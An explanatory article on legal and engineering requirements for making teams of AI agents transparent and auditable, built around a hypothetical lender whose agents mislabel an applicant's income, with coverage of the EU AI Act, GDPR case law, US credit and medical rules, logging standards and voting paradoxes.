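# Transparency and explainability requirements for teams of AI agents in high-stakes work

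## Teams of AI agents and why their decisions are hard to explain

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, works in steps towards a goal. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that divide a task and pass messages, files or instructions to one another. When such a system helps to decide on a loan, a diagnosis or a trade, the people affected may want reasons, and courts, supervisors and auditors may want proof. Transparency and explainability requirements are the legal duties, standards and engineering practices meant to provide these. Most of the methods behind them were developed for single models that turn one input into one output, but a team of agents reaches its result over many steps, and the basis for that result is spread across the agents.

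### Agents, tool calls and input contexts

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the outcome, and starts again until the task is done. A chatbot that gives one reply to one question has no such loop, and Reid and colleagues do not count it as an agent.

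The model only outputs text. To act, it outputs a request in a fixed format that names a tool and gives the details, such as a search of the credit files for a particular customer number. Ordinary software around the model carries out the request and returns the result as text. This exchange is called a tool call. Tools can search a database, run code, send an email or make a payment. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), points out that one agent can also call another as a tool.

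An agent's input context is everything it was given to read before it took a step: its instructions, the task, earlier messages, and the results of tool calls. The context has a size limit. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a 2025 account by the company that makes the Claude models, describes a lead agent that saves its plan to a separate memory because the software cuts off any context beyond 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The input context is the place to start when explaining a step later, because an agent cannot have relied on an applicant's tax return, for example, if neither the return nor anything drawn from it ever entered the context.

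Two agents can share a model and instructions and still be separate agents, because each has its own context. Under Reid and colleagues' definition, they form a multi-agent system once they can affect what each other does or knows. Often one member is an orchestrator, the agent or program that assigns subtasks and combines the results. In Anthropic's system, the lead agent starts several subagents, which search in parallel and send back condensed findings. They condense the findings so that the team can cover more material than one context could hold, but this means the lead agent works from summaries.

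How common such teams are depends on what counts as a team. IMDA says it is common for several agents to work together. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026 and found that deliberate coordination was rare outside software development. In customer-facing systems, a routing agent mostly handed a case to one specialist agent, with only one agent active at a time.

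### Chains, stars, trees and open discussion

Researchers draw a team as a graph. Each agent is a point, and an arrow from one agent to another means that the second can read the first one's output (*Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, 2025). A few shapes recur, and *ST-EVO* (2026) defines several of them. In a chain, each agent's output becomes the next one's input. In a star, a central agent assigns tasks to the agents around it. In a tree, a chief agent splits the task among helpers, which may split their parts again. In an open discussion, agents read and answer one another directly or through a shared board. Real systems mix these shapes, and some add or remove agents during a run, so even the list of participants can differ from one case to the next.

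The way a team is arranged affects how it tends to fail. In *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the failures that annotators had marked in 851 records of multi-agent runs. The mix of failure types differed between arrangements far more than chance would explain. In chains, facts from early stages failed to reach later ones. In stars, the central agent's check of the overall result drifted away from what the workers were doing. On shared boards, agents reinterpreted earlier notes. Teams of equals, which appeared only in two further sets of runs, waited for one another or confused their roles. Differences between the software frameworks might have caused some of this, so they also ran all four arrangements inside one framework, and the broad pattern held.

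### A lender with six agents

In a hypothetical example, a consumer lender uses an orchestrator that receives each loan application and passes the work to five other agents. A document reader extracts figures from bank statements and tax papers and writes a summary, which three assessors work from. The affordability assessor compares income with outgoings, the fraud assessor looks for contradictions between the application form and the documents, and the credit-history assessor, which an outside vendor supplies and runs, rates the applicant's repayment record. The orchestrator condenses their findings, and a decision writer turns them into a decision and a letter. Approvals go out directly, but a human officer must sign off on every refusal. The arrangement combines a star, because all messages pass through the orchestrator, with a chain, because the assessors cannot start until the document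 reader has finished.

A self-employed woman applies to borrow 15,000 euros over three years. She has earned 27,000 euros in nine months of trading, or 3,000 a month, so she enters a yearly income of 36,000 on the form. The document reader writes "annual income: 27,000". The affordability assessor divides this by twelve and gets 2,250 a month. Her rent of 900 and the new repayment of 480 would take 61 per cent of that, and the lender's limit is 50. They would take 46 per cent of her real monthly earnings.

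The fraud assessor reads the same summary and reports that the form overstates the applicant's documented income by a third. The vendor's credit-history assessor returns "borderline" and a short paragraph. The orchestrator writes in its summary, "Two of three assessors advise refusal", and the decision writer drafts a letter that cites insufficient income and information the lender could not verify. The officer reads the letter and the summary, sees nothing odd, and approves the letter. The applicant then asks why she was refused.

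IMDA describes a similar system already in use at Bank of Singapore, a subsidiary of OCBC. Its agents extract figures from clients' financial documents, then draft and check a memo on the source of the clients' wealth. They make no credit decisions, and staff validate the result. The constructed lender goes further by letting agents draft the credit decision.

### What makes the work high-stakes

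Work is high-stakes when a mistake can cause serious or irreversible harm. IMDA advises organisations to require human approval for final decisions in fields such as healthcare and law, and for irreversible actions such as payments and permanent deletion. Dayos, an automation company in IMDA's case studies, applies the same principle to its own IT requests. Its agent resets passwords without an engineer because a wrong reset is easy to reverse, but it does not handle security changes.

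In work like the lender's, the person affected may also have a right to reasons, as many loan applicants do by law, and someone has to answer for the result. An agent cannot answer for it, because software that may exist for only one run cannot meaningfully be dismissed or held liable. IMDA holds that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. At the lender, that includes the officer, who approved a refusal without seeing any of the applicant's papers.

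### Transparency, explainability and auditability

The applicant's question involves several properties that are easy to confuse. Even specialists often use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably, as Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues note in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026).

| Term | Meaning | Example at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | The availability of information about what a system is, what it did and on what basis | The lender tells applicants that agents assess their papers, and lists the data the agents use |
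| Explainability | The degree to which a given person can come to understand why the system reached a result | The applicant understands that the system treated nine months of earnings as twelve |
| Interpretability of a model's internals | The degree to which people can understand the computations inside a model | A researcher works out which internal patterns led the fraud assessor's model to output "overstates" |
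| Observability | The degree to which operators can see what a running system is doing | An engineer sees on a dashboard that the document reader failed once and tried again |
| Auditability | The property of leaving enough trustworthy evidence for an outsider to reconstruct and judge what happened | An inspector can retrieve the tax papers, the summary and every later message, and can tell whether anyone has altered them |
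| Accountability | The ability to determine whether the system kept to the rules and who answers for a breach | The inspector finds that the lender's policy required a full-year estimate, and that the head of lending answers for the error |

The distinction between the last two terms comes from *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which adds a third, auditing. Accountability is the goal, auditability is a property of the system, and auditing is the work of reconstructing what happened, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. An audit can therefore fail because nobody carried it out competently or because the system left too little to examine. Only better records can fix the second problem, which is why Nian and colleagues hold that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. Auditability does not guarantee accountability, however, because someone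 still has to examine the records.

Similarly, observability falls short of auditability. A dashboard may show every tool the agents called but not who approved the refusal. An engineer looking for a fault may not notice the omission, but an inspector would. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) likewise lists auditability, legibility and human oversight as separate principles for managing agents.

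Unlike the other properties, explainability depends on who receives the explanation. A complete file of messages might satisfy the inspector without helping the applicant understand the decision. The refusal letter is easy to read, but it presents the consequences of a false figure as facts about her.

### Three difficulties that a single model does not have

The first difficulty is that the reasons for a decision are spread over several agents. A perfect explanation of why the affordability assessor advised refusal would be that 1,380 euros is more than half of 2,250. This would miss the error, which happened in another agent. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) observes that research on the internals of models explains a single step of a single model, whereas an agent's success or failure depends on a whole sequence of states, actions and observations. A lone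 agent that works for many steps already has this problem. In a team, the steps also take place in separate contexts, and there may be no agent that has read everything that mattered.

Explanations of the individual agents also can't simply be added up to explain the team's decision. Zhu and colleagues show why with SHAP, a standard method that gives each of a model's inputs a share of the credit for its output. It compares the model's outputs with and without that input, for every combination of the other inputs. Applied to the lender's six agents instead of a model's inputs, SHAP would require 64 combinations. Only eight of those include the orchestrator, the document reader and the decision writer, and the lender's system produces no decision unless all three are present. The other 56 combinations therefore give no decision to compare. SHAP assumes that parts can stand in for one another,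 but agents in a sequence depend on one another's work. Roth, Edwards and colleagues (2026) conclude in *From Models to Systems* that explanations must cover the whole system, including which tools it used and how their results influenced what followed.

Reid and colleagues describe how one agent's faulty output becomes another's accepted input, often with wider consequences at each step. At the lender, the mistake also changed form. It began as a wrong label on a correct number, became an apparent breach of the affordability limit, and then became a suspicion of dishonesty. The letter omitted the original figure of 27,000 and contained no other numbers, so a reader could not have found the mistake by checking its figures. The officer saw two grounds for refusal, but both came from the same mistake.

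Careful design can reduce this. Reid and colleagues recommend structured handoffs, in which agents fill in a fixed form instead of writing free text. A required field for the period the income covers would probably have exposed the missing three months. They also found that many tightly controlled systems pass on the original material in full, which makes misunderstandings unlikely. The lender could have sent the tax papers to every assessor, but that would have meant longer contexts and more agents handling private documents, including one outside the company. Even then, an assessor might have relied on the summary.

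Finally, there may be nobody who holds the whole record. Reid and colleagues list this as a risk even where one organisation runs every agent, because the information needed to reconstruct a decision is split across the agents' separate contexts. Outside suppliers make the problem worse. IMDA warns that it can be hard to find out what information a third party's agent relied on and what it inferred. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that delegates a task to a second agent, which then fetches sensitive data. If the log records only the second agent's request, it shows which agent fetched the data but not which agent delegated the task, so the chain of responsibility is broken.

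The lender keeps the orchestrator's messages on its own servers and the officer's approval in a case-management system. The credit-history assessor's input context, if anyone kept it, is with the vendor. The orchestrator had sent the faulty summary to that agent too, so the lender cannot tell from its own files whether "borderline" reflected the applicant's repayment record or the same wrong income figure.

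## What laws and supervisors require

Several laws, with different wording and start dates, determine what the lender owes the refused applicant and what its logs must contain. The lender can keep track of them in a list with one line per duty, stating who can claim something, what they can claim, in what form and from what date. To draw up the list, the lender identifies everyone who may ask it for something, such as the applicant, the officer who signs refusals and the authority that inspects it, and finds the rule behind each request. Each line should also show whether the rule is already in force, because guidance, drafts and laws with a later start date bind nobody yet.

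Suppose the lender is based in an EU country and built its system for its own use, except for the credit-history assessor, which it bought. Most of its duties then come from two EU laws. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest obligations on uses of AI it classes as high-risk. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data since 2018.

### Whether six agents are one system

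Annex III of the AI Act lists the stand-alone uses that count as high-risk, including evaluating people's creditworthiness. But the Act regulates "AI systems" and has no rule for deciding whether agents that work together are one system or several. If each agent counted as a separate system, the lender could argue that the document reader only extracts figures and that the fraud assessor doesn't judge creditworthiness. Both agents, including the one that made the mistake, would then fall outside the high-risk rules.

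The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats several AI systems as one system when their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. It applies the same rule to agents that coordinate through linked actions, so that nobody can avoid the high-risk rules by splitting a system into parts. A module that would be exempt on its own loses its exemption inside such a system.

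Preparatory functions can stay exempt if they are genuinely separable and their outputs do not materially influence the individual case. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits is exempt because the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. The lender's document reader also writes summaries, but its assessors work only from those summaries and the officer never opens the tax papers. Systems that profile people also cannot be exempt, and under the GDPR profiling includes using personal data to evaluate someone's economic situation by automated means.

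The fraud assessor is a harder case. Annex III leaves out AI that detects financial fraud, and the Commission's draft excludes it even if a creditworthiness assessment later uses its output. But the lender's orchestrator counted the fraud finding as one of two votes for refusal, which fits the draft's description of a combined system. The draft does not settle which passage prevails. The lender should include the fraud assessor anyway, because the lender could not explain this refusal without it.

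Whether the use falls under Annex III depends on the system's intended purpose, so the officer's signature does not affect it. The applicant's self-employment does not exempt the use either, because the lender evaluates her personal finances. The purpose of the loan could matter, because the Commission does not regard leisure and travel loans as essential services. But a system that handles both essential and non-essential loans is high-risk as a whole.

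None of this is binding. The Commission took comments on the draft until 23 July 2026, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Until it does, it is safer to assume that the team counts as one system.

### The AI Act's duties and their dates

The high-risk rules were due to apply to credit systems from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the law firm Cooley, the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment in the first group and medical devices in the second, so a team of diagnostic agents inside a medical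 device would have eight months longer than the lender.

Systems already on the market before their deadline are exempt from the new obligations until their design changes significantly. The lender probably can't rely on this exemption for long, because developers of agent systems often replace the underlying model or add an assessor, and either could well be a significant change.

The Act divides its duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. The lender is both a provider and a deployer.

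The record-keeping rule, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* reproduces with its new dates, requires a high-risk system to be technically able to log events automatically over its lifetime. The logs must capture events relevant to three purposes: spotting risks and substantial modifications, the provider's monitoring of the system after release, and the deployer's monitoring of its operation. Article 12(3) also sets minimum fields, but only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that pick out faces in a crowd. Their logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For a credit decision, the lender has to work out from the three purposes what to log.

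Article 13 requires the provider to design the system so that deployers can interpret its output, and to supply instructions that cover its accuracy, its known risks, the input it needs and the arrangements for human oversight. Where relevant, the instructions must also explain how to collect, store and read the logs. When a company builds a system for itself, the officer still needs the same information as an outside customer would.

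Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The lender's officer had the authority to reject the draft letter, but to use that authority well, the officer would have needed access to the tax papers and to see the income figure beside its source.

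Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions must keep these logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires. Six months is short for a lender, because an applicant might complain after a year and problems with a three-year loan can appear long after its approval logs have expired. However, privacy law also limits how long the lender may keep personal data. The lender's duty covers only logs under its control, so it does not extend to the logs of the vendor's agent, which the lender does not hold.

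Under Article 26, the deployer must tell people, such as the applicant, that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. Article 86 gives people the right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer if a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects them and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right still applies when a person signs off on the decision, because the decision only has to be based on the system's output. But Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, and only if the system is high-risk. The European Commission gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for that classification, so the lender can plan for the same date here.

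### Draft standards for logging

Because Article 12 gives so little detail, providers are waiting for harmonised technical standards, which are European standards that the EU cites in its Official Journal. A system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, they had by then published only the standard on quality management.

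Two drafts cover logging. The first, prEN 18229-1, is the logging part of the *AI trustworthiness framework*, which the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart (CENELEC) wrote to support the AI Act. On 28 May 2026 it entered the enquiry stage, in which national members comment. Publication is planned for 30 May 2027, six months before the deadline for credit systems. To save time, the standards bodies decided that a draft would need no final vote if its enquiry was positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) adds that comments from the enquiry would then go into the next version, so objections raised now might not change the text that providers first have to follow.

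The draft sets out how providers should choose which events to log, along with requirements for storage, protection and documentation. The level of traceability depends on the possible harm. If the harm is irreversible, for example, the provider must keep logs long enough for someone to identify and attribute it. An event can also be something that should have happened but did not. This is useful for teams of agents, where a missing message may matter as much as a wrong one.

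Its definition of traceability is narrower than an applicant might hope. The logs must allow an authority or the provider to verify that the system was working as the released version should and within its intended purpose. The lender's system could pass that test on the day of the refusal, because it was the approved version, it was assessing a loan, and every agent completed its task. Showing that one agent had treated nine months of earnings as twelve requires the content of the messages as well as evidence that the system was running properly.

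The international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), is more general than the European draft, which refers to it. ISO/IEC 24970 sets out when a system should make a log entry, what the entry should contain and who may read it. Triggers include software errors, unusual inputs, users' requests and their outcomes, signs of bias, gradual changes in the model's behaviour, and human interventions. *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrotechnical association VDE, lists the contents of an entry as error details, the steps taken to handle the error, and context such as times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identities. By June 2026, ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft, as Smith reported in *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), but neither standard was final.

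An income figure of 27,000 euros is neither a software error nor an unusual input, so error-based triggers would have missed the lender's mistake. ISO/IEC 24970 acknowledges in its introduction that developers cannot fully know what is worth logging until a system is running, and that what matters can change as the system interacts with other AI systems. It also warns that logging adds cost and can slow a system down. The lender can use both drafts as a starting point, but it should also log each agent's inputs and outputs on its own initiative.

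### What the applicant can demand under data protection law

The GDPR already gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as too poor a risk. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, but the information it supplied suggested that her credit standing was very good.

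An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should receive the mathematical formula, the value given to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data were given the same value. The Court of Justice instead held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, easy to access and understandable, and must show her which of her data the agency used and how.

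Neither an algorithm nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The right exists so that people can give their view of an automated decision or contest it, and they need to understand the reasons for the decision to do either. The Court added that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining. The lender therefore cannot answer the applicant by sending a complete file of messages between agents, or by saying that six agents took part and nobody can summarise what they did.

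The word "actually" rules out a plausible reason composed afterwards. If Dun & Bradstreet's real assessment differed from the one it had described to the customer, the company had to explain how it reached the real one. The lender therefore needs records of what its agents did, even though it will never show the applicant most of those records.

The Court suggested that one way to explain a credit profile is to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. The lender could write that it took her income to be 2,250 euros a month, and that with 2,760 or more her rent and repayment would have stayed within its limit. She would see at once that the first figure was wrong. But this explains only the affordability check. To say what would have changed the refusal, the lender would have to rerun the whole team of agents with the right income, because the fraud finding also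 depended on that figure and the vendor's rating may have too.

The lender can't reject the applicant's request merely because the vendor calls its method confidential. A company that considers part of the information a trade secret must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had excluded access as a general rule whenever it would reveal a business secret, and the Court found that incompatible with the GDPR.

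The right to an explanation, however, covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and an officer approved this one. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities require human involvement to be more than a token gesture, so a court might well disregard an approval from someone who had not seen the evidence. The Court of Justice closed a related loophole in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, which treats a credit agency's automated score as a decision in itself if a lender draws strongly on it. The vendor's rating could fall under that rule, depending on how much weight the officer gave it.

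The applicant has two other routes that do not depend on this point. The GDPR's general right of access lets her see the personal data the lender holds about her, including data it generated itself, and have errors corrected. She would then see the entry "annual income: 27,000". The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, covers any creditworthiness assessment that *involves* automated processing of personal data. It gives consumers the right to get a clear explanation from the lender, express their view, and ask for a review of the assessment and the decision. This is probably the lender's most immediate duty to explain, because it applies however carefully the officer read the file.

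### Finance and medicine in the United States

A US version of the lender would owe the applicant reasons under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, which make no exception for complicated software. A creditor must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. A reference to internal policy or a failed score is not specific enough, and the official commentary requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors the creditor considered.

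Unlike its European counterparts, this duty applies whether a person or a machine made the decision, but it requires less detail. Regulation B's sample notice includes reasons such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" and "unable to verify income". The lender's letter gave much the same two reasons, so it might have met the rule's formal requirements without disclosing the false figure behind both.

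For securities firms, the most direct statement on agents comes from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the body that oversees US brokers under government supervision. FINRA's *GenAI*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report, warns that agents' complicated, multi-step reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace or explain, which complicates auditing. It suggests that firms consider storing prompts and outputs, recording which model version they used and when, and tracking agents' actions and decisions. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, a FINRA executive, describes agents that generate trading strategies and carry out transactions, and notes that the publication creates no new requirements. Existing rules apply regardless of the technology, so a broker whose agents trade must still supervise that activity and keep the usual records. Its list of duties should start from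 those rules, with FINRA's suggestions as ways to meet them.

The US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration does not regulate it as one. To qualify, the software must let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on it when they diagnose or treat a patient. Among other conditions, it must also give its recommendations to professionals, not patients, and must not analyse medical images.

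A team of agents can easily fail the test of independent review. Suppose one agent summarizes a patient's record, another compares the summary with treatment guidelines, and a third recommends a drug. A doctor who sees only the recommendation and a fluent justification cannot check whether the first agent left out an allergy. Links to the guideline and the relevant entries in the record would help, as would a note of any missing information. A developer who cannot provide these should expect to treat the software as a medical device.

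### When the agents belong to different firms

Treating a team as one system settles whether the high-risk rules apply, but not which company must follow them. The lender is fairly clearly the provider of the combined system, because it put that system into service under its own name. The vendor probably has duties too. The Commission's draft classes a credit agency's scoring system as high-risk even if another company uses the score to decide on the loan, and the vendor's agent does similar work.

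Article 25 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and a supplier of one of its components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The lender should use that contract to secure the credit-history assessor's logs, input contexts and model version. Without such terms, the lender might be unable to explain what "borderline" meant, even if each company kept its own logs as the Act requires.

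A company takes on a provider's duties if it puts its name on another company's high-risk system, substantially modifies such a system, or puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use, for example by instructing an AI office assistant to assess loan applicants. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how these rules apply along a chain of suppliers.

Liability is less clear when an orchestrator chooses other companies' agents during a run. Anita Srinivasan, a law student writing in 2026 for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, argues that current liability rules assume one identifiable system that a person authorised. A California law, AB 316, stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own. But it does not divide responsibility among three companies whose agents were first combined for a single task.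 Product liability law has rules for component makers, but courts developed them for parts that a manufacturer selected in advance. A victim who sues all the companies would still need to show what each one contributed, which is nearly impossible without a record of the instructions and data that passed between the agents.

Srinivasan proposes a legal duty to log every handoff, verifiable identities that link each agent to its developer, and explicit rules for dividing liability. One option is to presume that the orchestrator's developer bears primary responsibility unless it can prove otherwise. Victims would then know whom to sue, and the company best placed to choose reliable agents would have a reason to be careful. The developer would need the chance to prove otherwise because the presumption could burden it even when a customer connected the agents.

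European law already solves part of this problem for physical harm. The revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products marketed after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. When several companies are liable, an injured person can claim full compensation from any one of them, and the companies can then divide the cost among themselves. A patient injured by a faulty team of diagnostic agents could use the directive, but the loan applicant could not, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, not the financial loss from a refused loan.

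### The lender's list

The table below applies these rules to the lender as of December 2026. It assumes that the six agents form one high-risk system and that the system will have changed enough by the deadline to lose any exemption for older systems.

| Who can claim it | What the lender must provide or secure | Form | From when, and under which law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Her personal data, including the income figure and any rating, and correction of errors | A copy on request, normally within a month | Now: GDPR, Articles 15 and 16 |
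| Applicant | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | A short explanation in plain language, if the decision counts as solely automated | Now: GDPR, Article 15, and case C-203/22 |
| Applicant | An explanation of the credit assessment, a chance to respond, and a review | On request, with a person involved | 20 November 2026: Consumer Credit Directive, through national law |
| Data protection authority or court | Information that the lender or vendor wants to withhold from her as a trade secret | Disclosure to the authority or court, which decides what she may see | Now: case C-203/22 |
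| Applicant | Notice that a high-risk AI system helps to decide on her loan | A notice to each applicant | 2 December 2027: AI Act, Article 26 |
| Applicant | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | A clear explanation on request, where other EU law gives no such right | 2 December 2027: AI Act, Article 86 |
| Officer who signs refusals | Instructions, training, and a real ability to check and override the result | Written instructions and a suitable review screen | 2 December 2027: AI Act, Articles 13, 14 and 26 |
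| Supervisory authority | Automatic logs covering the whole team | Records kept for at least six months, within the lender's financial records | 2 December 2027: AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 |
| Lender, from the vendor | Information and technical access for the credit-history assessor | A written contract | 2 December 2027: AI Act, Article 25, though the lender needs it now to answer applicants |

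## Setting the test an explanation must pass

The lender now knows whom it owes an explanation, but not how to tell whether an explanation is good enough. Its refusal letter was short and plainly worded, but the applicant could not use it to find the mistake. To judge such letters, the lender has to decide how much of the system each explanation should cover and what a reader should be able to do with it.

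### A step, an exchange and a result

An explanation of one agent's step covers why its input context led it to produce a particular output, such as the affordability assessor's advice to refuse. An explanation of an exchange covers what one agent passed to another and what changed or was left out, such as the nine months that the document reader omitted from its summary. An explanation of the result covers why the whole system reached its decision, including how the orchestrator combined the agents' findings.

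Most existing methods explain individual steps. Chaduvula and colleagues applied SHAP and a similar method to records of whole runs. The methods could show which kinds of behaviour tended to go with success across many runs, but not reliably which requirement an agent had broken in a particular failed run. Someone who has to explain one refusal needs to know which requirement the agent broke.

The lender could explain this applicant's result by collecting a good explanation of every step and message, because the result traces back to one summary. In other cases, the team's decision has no reason that the team accepts, even though every agent can explain itself perfectly.

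### A refusal without a majority reason

Suppose the lender replaces its specialists with three assessors that each judge the whole application. The lender's policy is to approve a loan only if the applicant's income is verified and the debt is affordable. The assessors all apply the policy correctly, but they interpret the evidence differently.

| | Income verified? | Debt affordable? | Approve? |
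|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assessor B | Yes | No | No |
| Assessor C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

The team accepts that the applicant meets both conditions but refuses the loan. A letter citing either unverified income or unaffordable debt would contradict two of the three assessors.

Legal scholars noticed this pattern in courts with several judges and called it the doctrinal paradox. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, showed that it can affect any group that votes on connected questions, and named the general problem the discursive dilemma. One of their examples has the same votes as the table, and the defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) finds earlier versions of the problem in work by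 Vacca from 1922 and Guilbaud from 1952. Mongin (2012) insists on keeping the two problems separate. The doctrinal paradox is that two ways of deciding a case give different results, while the discursive dilemma is that people with consistent views can hold inconsistent views as a group.

Changing the majority needed does not help. List and Pettit proved that the same weakness affects every voting rule that accepts any consistent set of views from the members, counts all members equally, and settles each question only by the votes on it, in the same way for every question. An example with three assessors shows why. Two of them hold that the income is verified, two that the debt is affordable, and two that the conditions are not both met. If two votes are enough to accept a statement, the team accepts all three, which contradict one another. If two votes are not enough, the team must reject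 "the income is verified" and accept its opposite, which has only one vote. One vote is then enough, so the team must also accept assessor A's view that both conditions are met, even though it has just rejected one of them.

The lender must drop one of the requirements. It could let the assessors vote on each condition and derive the decision from the results. The applicant would then get the loan, and a majority would support each reason, although two of the three assessors would have refused her. Or it could count only the votes on the decision and accept that some refusals have no shared reason. Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, advise courts to make this choice openly by holding a "metavote" on the method, weighing factors such as how serious the consequences are and whether the outcome or the reasoning matters more. A lender should choose before any applications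 arrive, because an orchestrator able to pick the method case by case could produce either result. Voting on the conditions makes decisions easier to explain, but it approves some loans that most assessors consider unsafe.

If the lender keeps the vote on the decision, it can still write a truthful letter. Two of three assessments came out for refusal, one because the applicant's income could not be verified and one because her debt was rated too high. Her income passed in two assessments and so did her debt, but a loan requires two assessments in which both pass. The lender would have approved the loan if her income had passed in the first of the two unfavorable assessments. The voting rule belongs in this letter because the same votes under a different rule would have led to approval. The rule also seems to be part of the "procedure and principles actually applied" that the Court of Justice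 requires companies to explain.

### Four tests for an explanation

The lender can test an explanation by recruiting people like the intended readers, giving them the explanation, and setting them tasks. A comparison group should do the same tasks without the explanation, because some people will guess correctly. Asking readers whether the explanation is clear will not reveal much, since they would have rated the refusal letter as clear.

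One task is to predict what the system would do if a single fact changed. The tester then changes that fact, reruns the whole team and compares the result with the prediction. Several runs are better than one because a language model can give different outputs for the same input.

Another is to name the deciding step, meaning one where a different output, used by the later agents, would have changed the result. For the refused applicant, that is the document reader's summary. The three-way vote has more than one deciding step, because the application would have been approved if either B or C had voted differently, and a good explanation should lead the reader to both.

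Readers should also be able to spot a wrong result. The tester needs to show them both right and wrong decisions, and count the right ones they reject as well as the errors they catch, because someone who rejects everything will catch every error. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) separates this ability from prediction. A reader could correctly predict that the lender refuses anyone in the applicant's position who earns less than 2,760 euros a month without noticing that 2,250 is the wrong figure for her income.

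Finally, the reader should be able to contest the decision by disputing a specific fact with evidence. The tester should submit such evidence and check that it reaches every finding that relied on that fact.

| Test | What the tester asks | With the letter as sent | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict | Would the lender approve you if you earned 3,000 euros a month? | The applicant can only guess | The figures and limit the lender used, and which findings depend on them |
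| Name the deciding step | What would have had to go differently? | An inspector would probably blame the affordability check | The document reader's summary next to the tax papers |
| Spot a wrong result | Is this refusal correct? | The officer thought so | The income figure with its source and period |
| Contest | What do you dispute, and how can you prove it? | "Insufficient income" gives her nothing specific to correct | The disputed figure, and a reviewer who can rerun every agent that used it |

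None of the laws on the lender's list sets a pass mark, so the lender has to choose one for each group of readers, and it should do so before seeing the scores. Unlike applicants, the inspector needs to name the faulty agent.

### What builders say different readers need

For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people at a large technology company who had built multi-agent systems and used them in their daily work. Eight had technical jobs, and the others were in roles such as product management and design. For up to an hour each, they described what they had built, how they used it and what transparency meant to them. Only one question was directly about transparency, but the participants kept returning to the subject.

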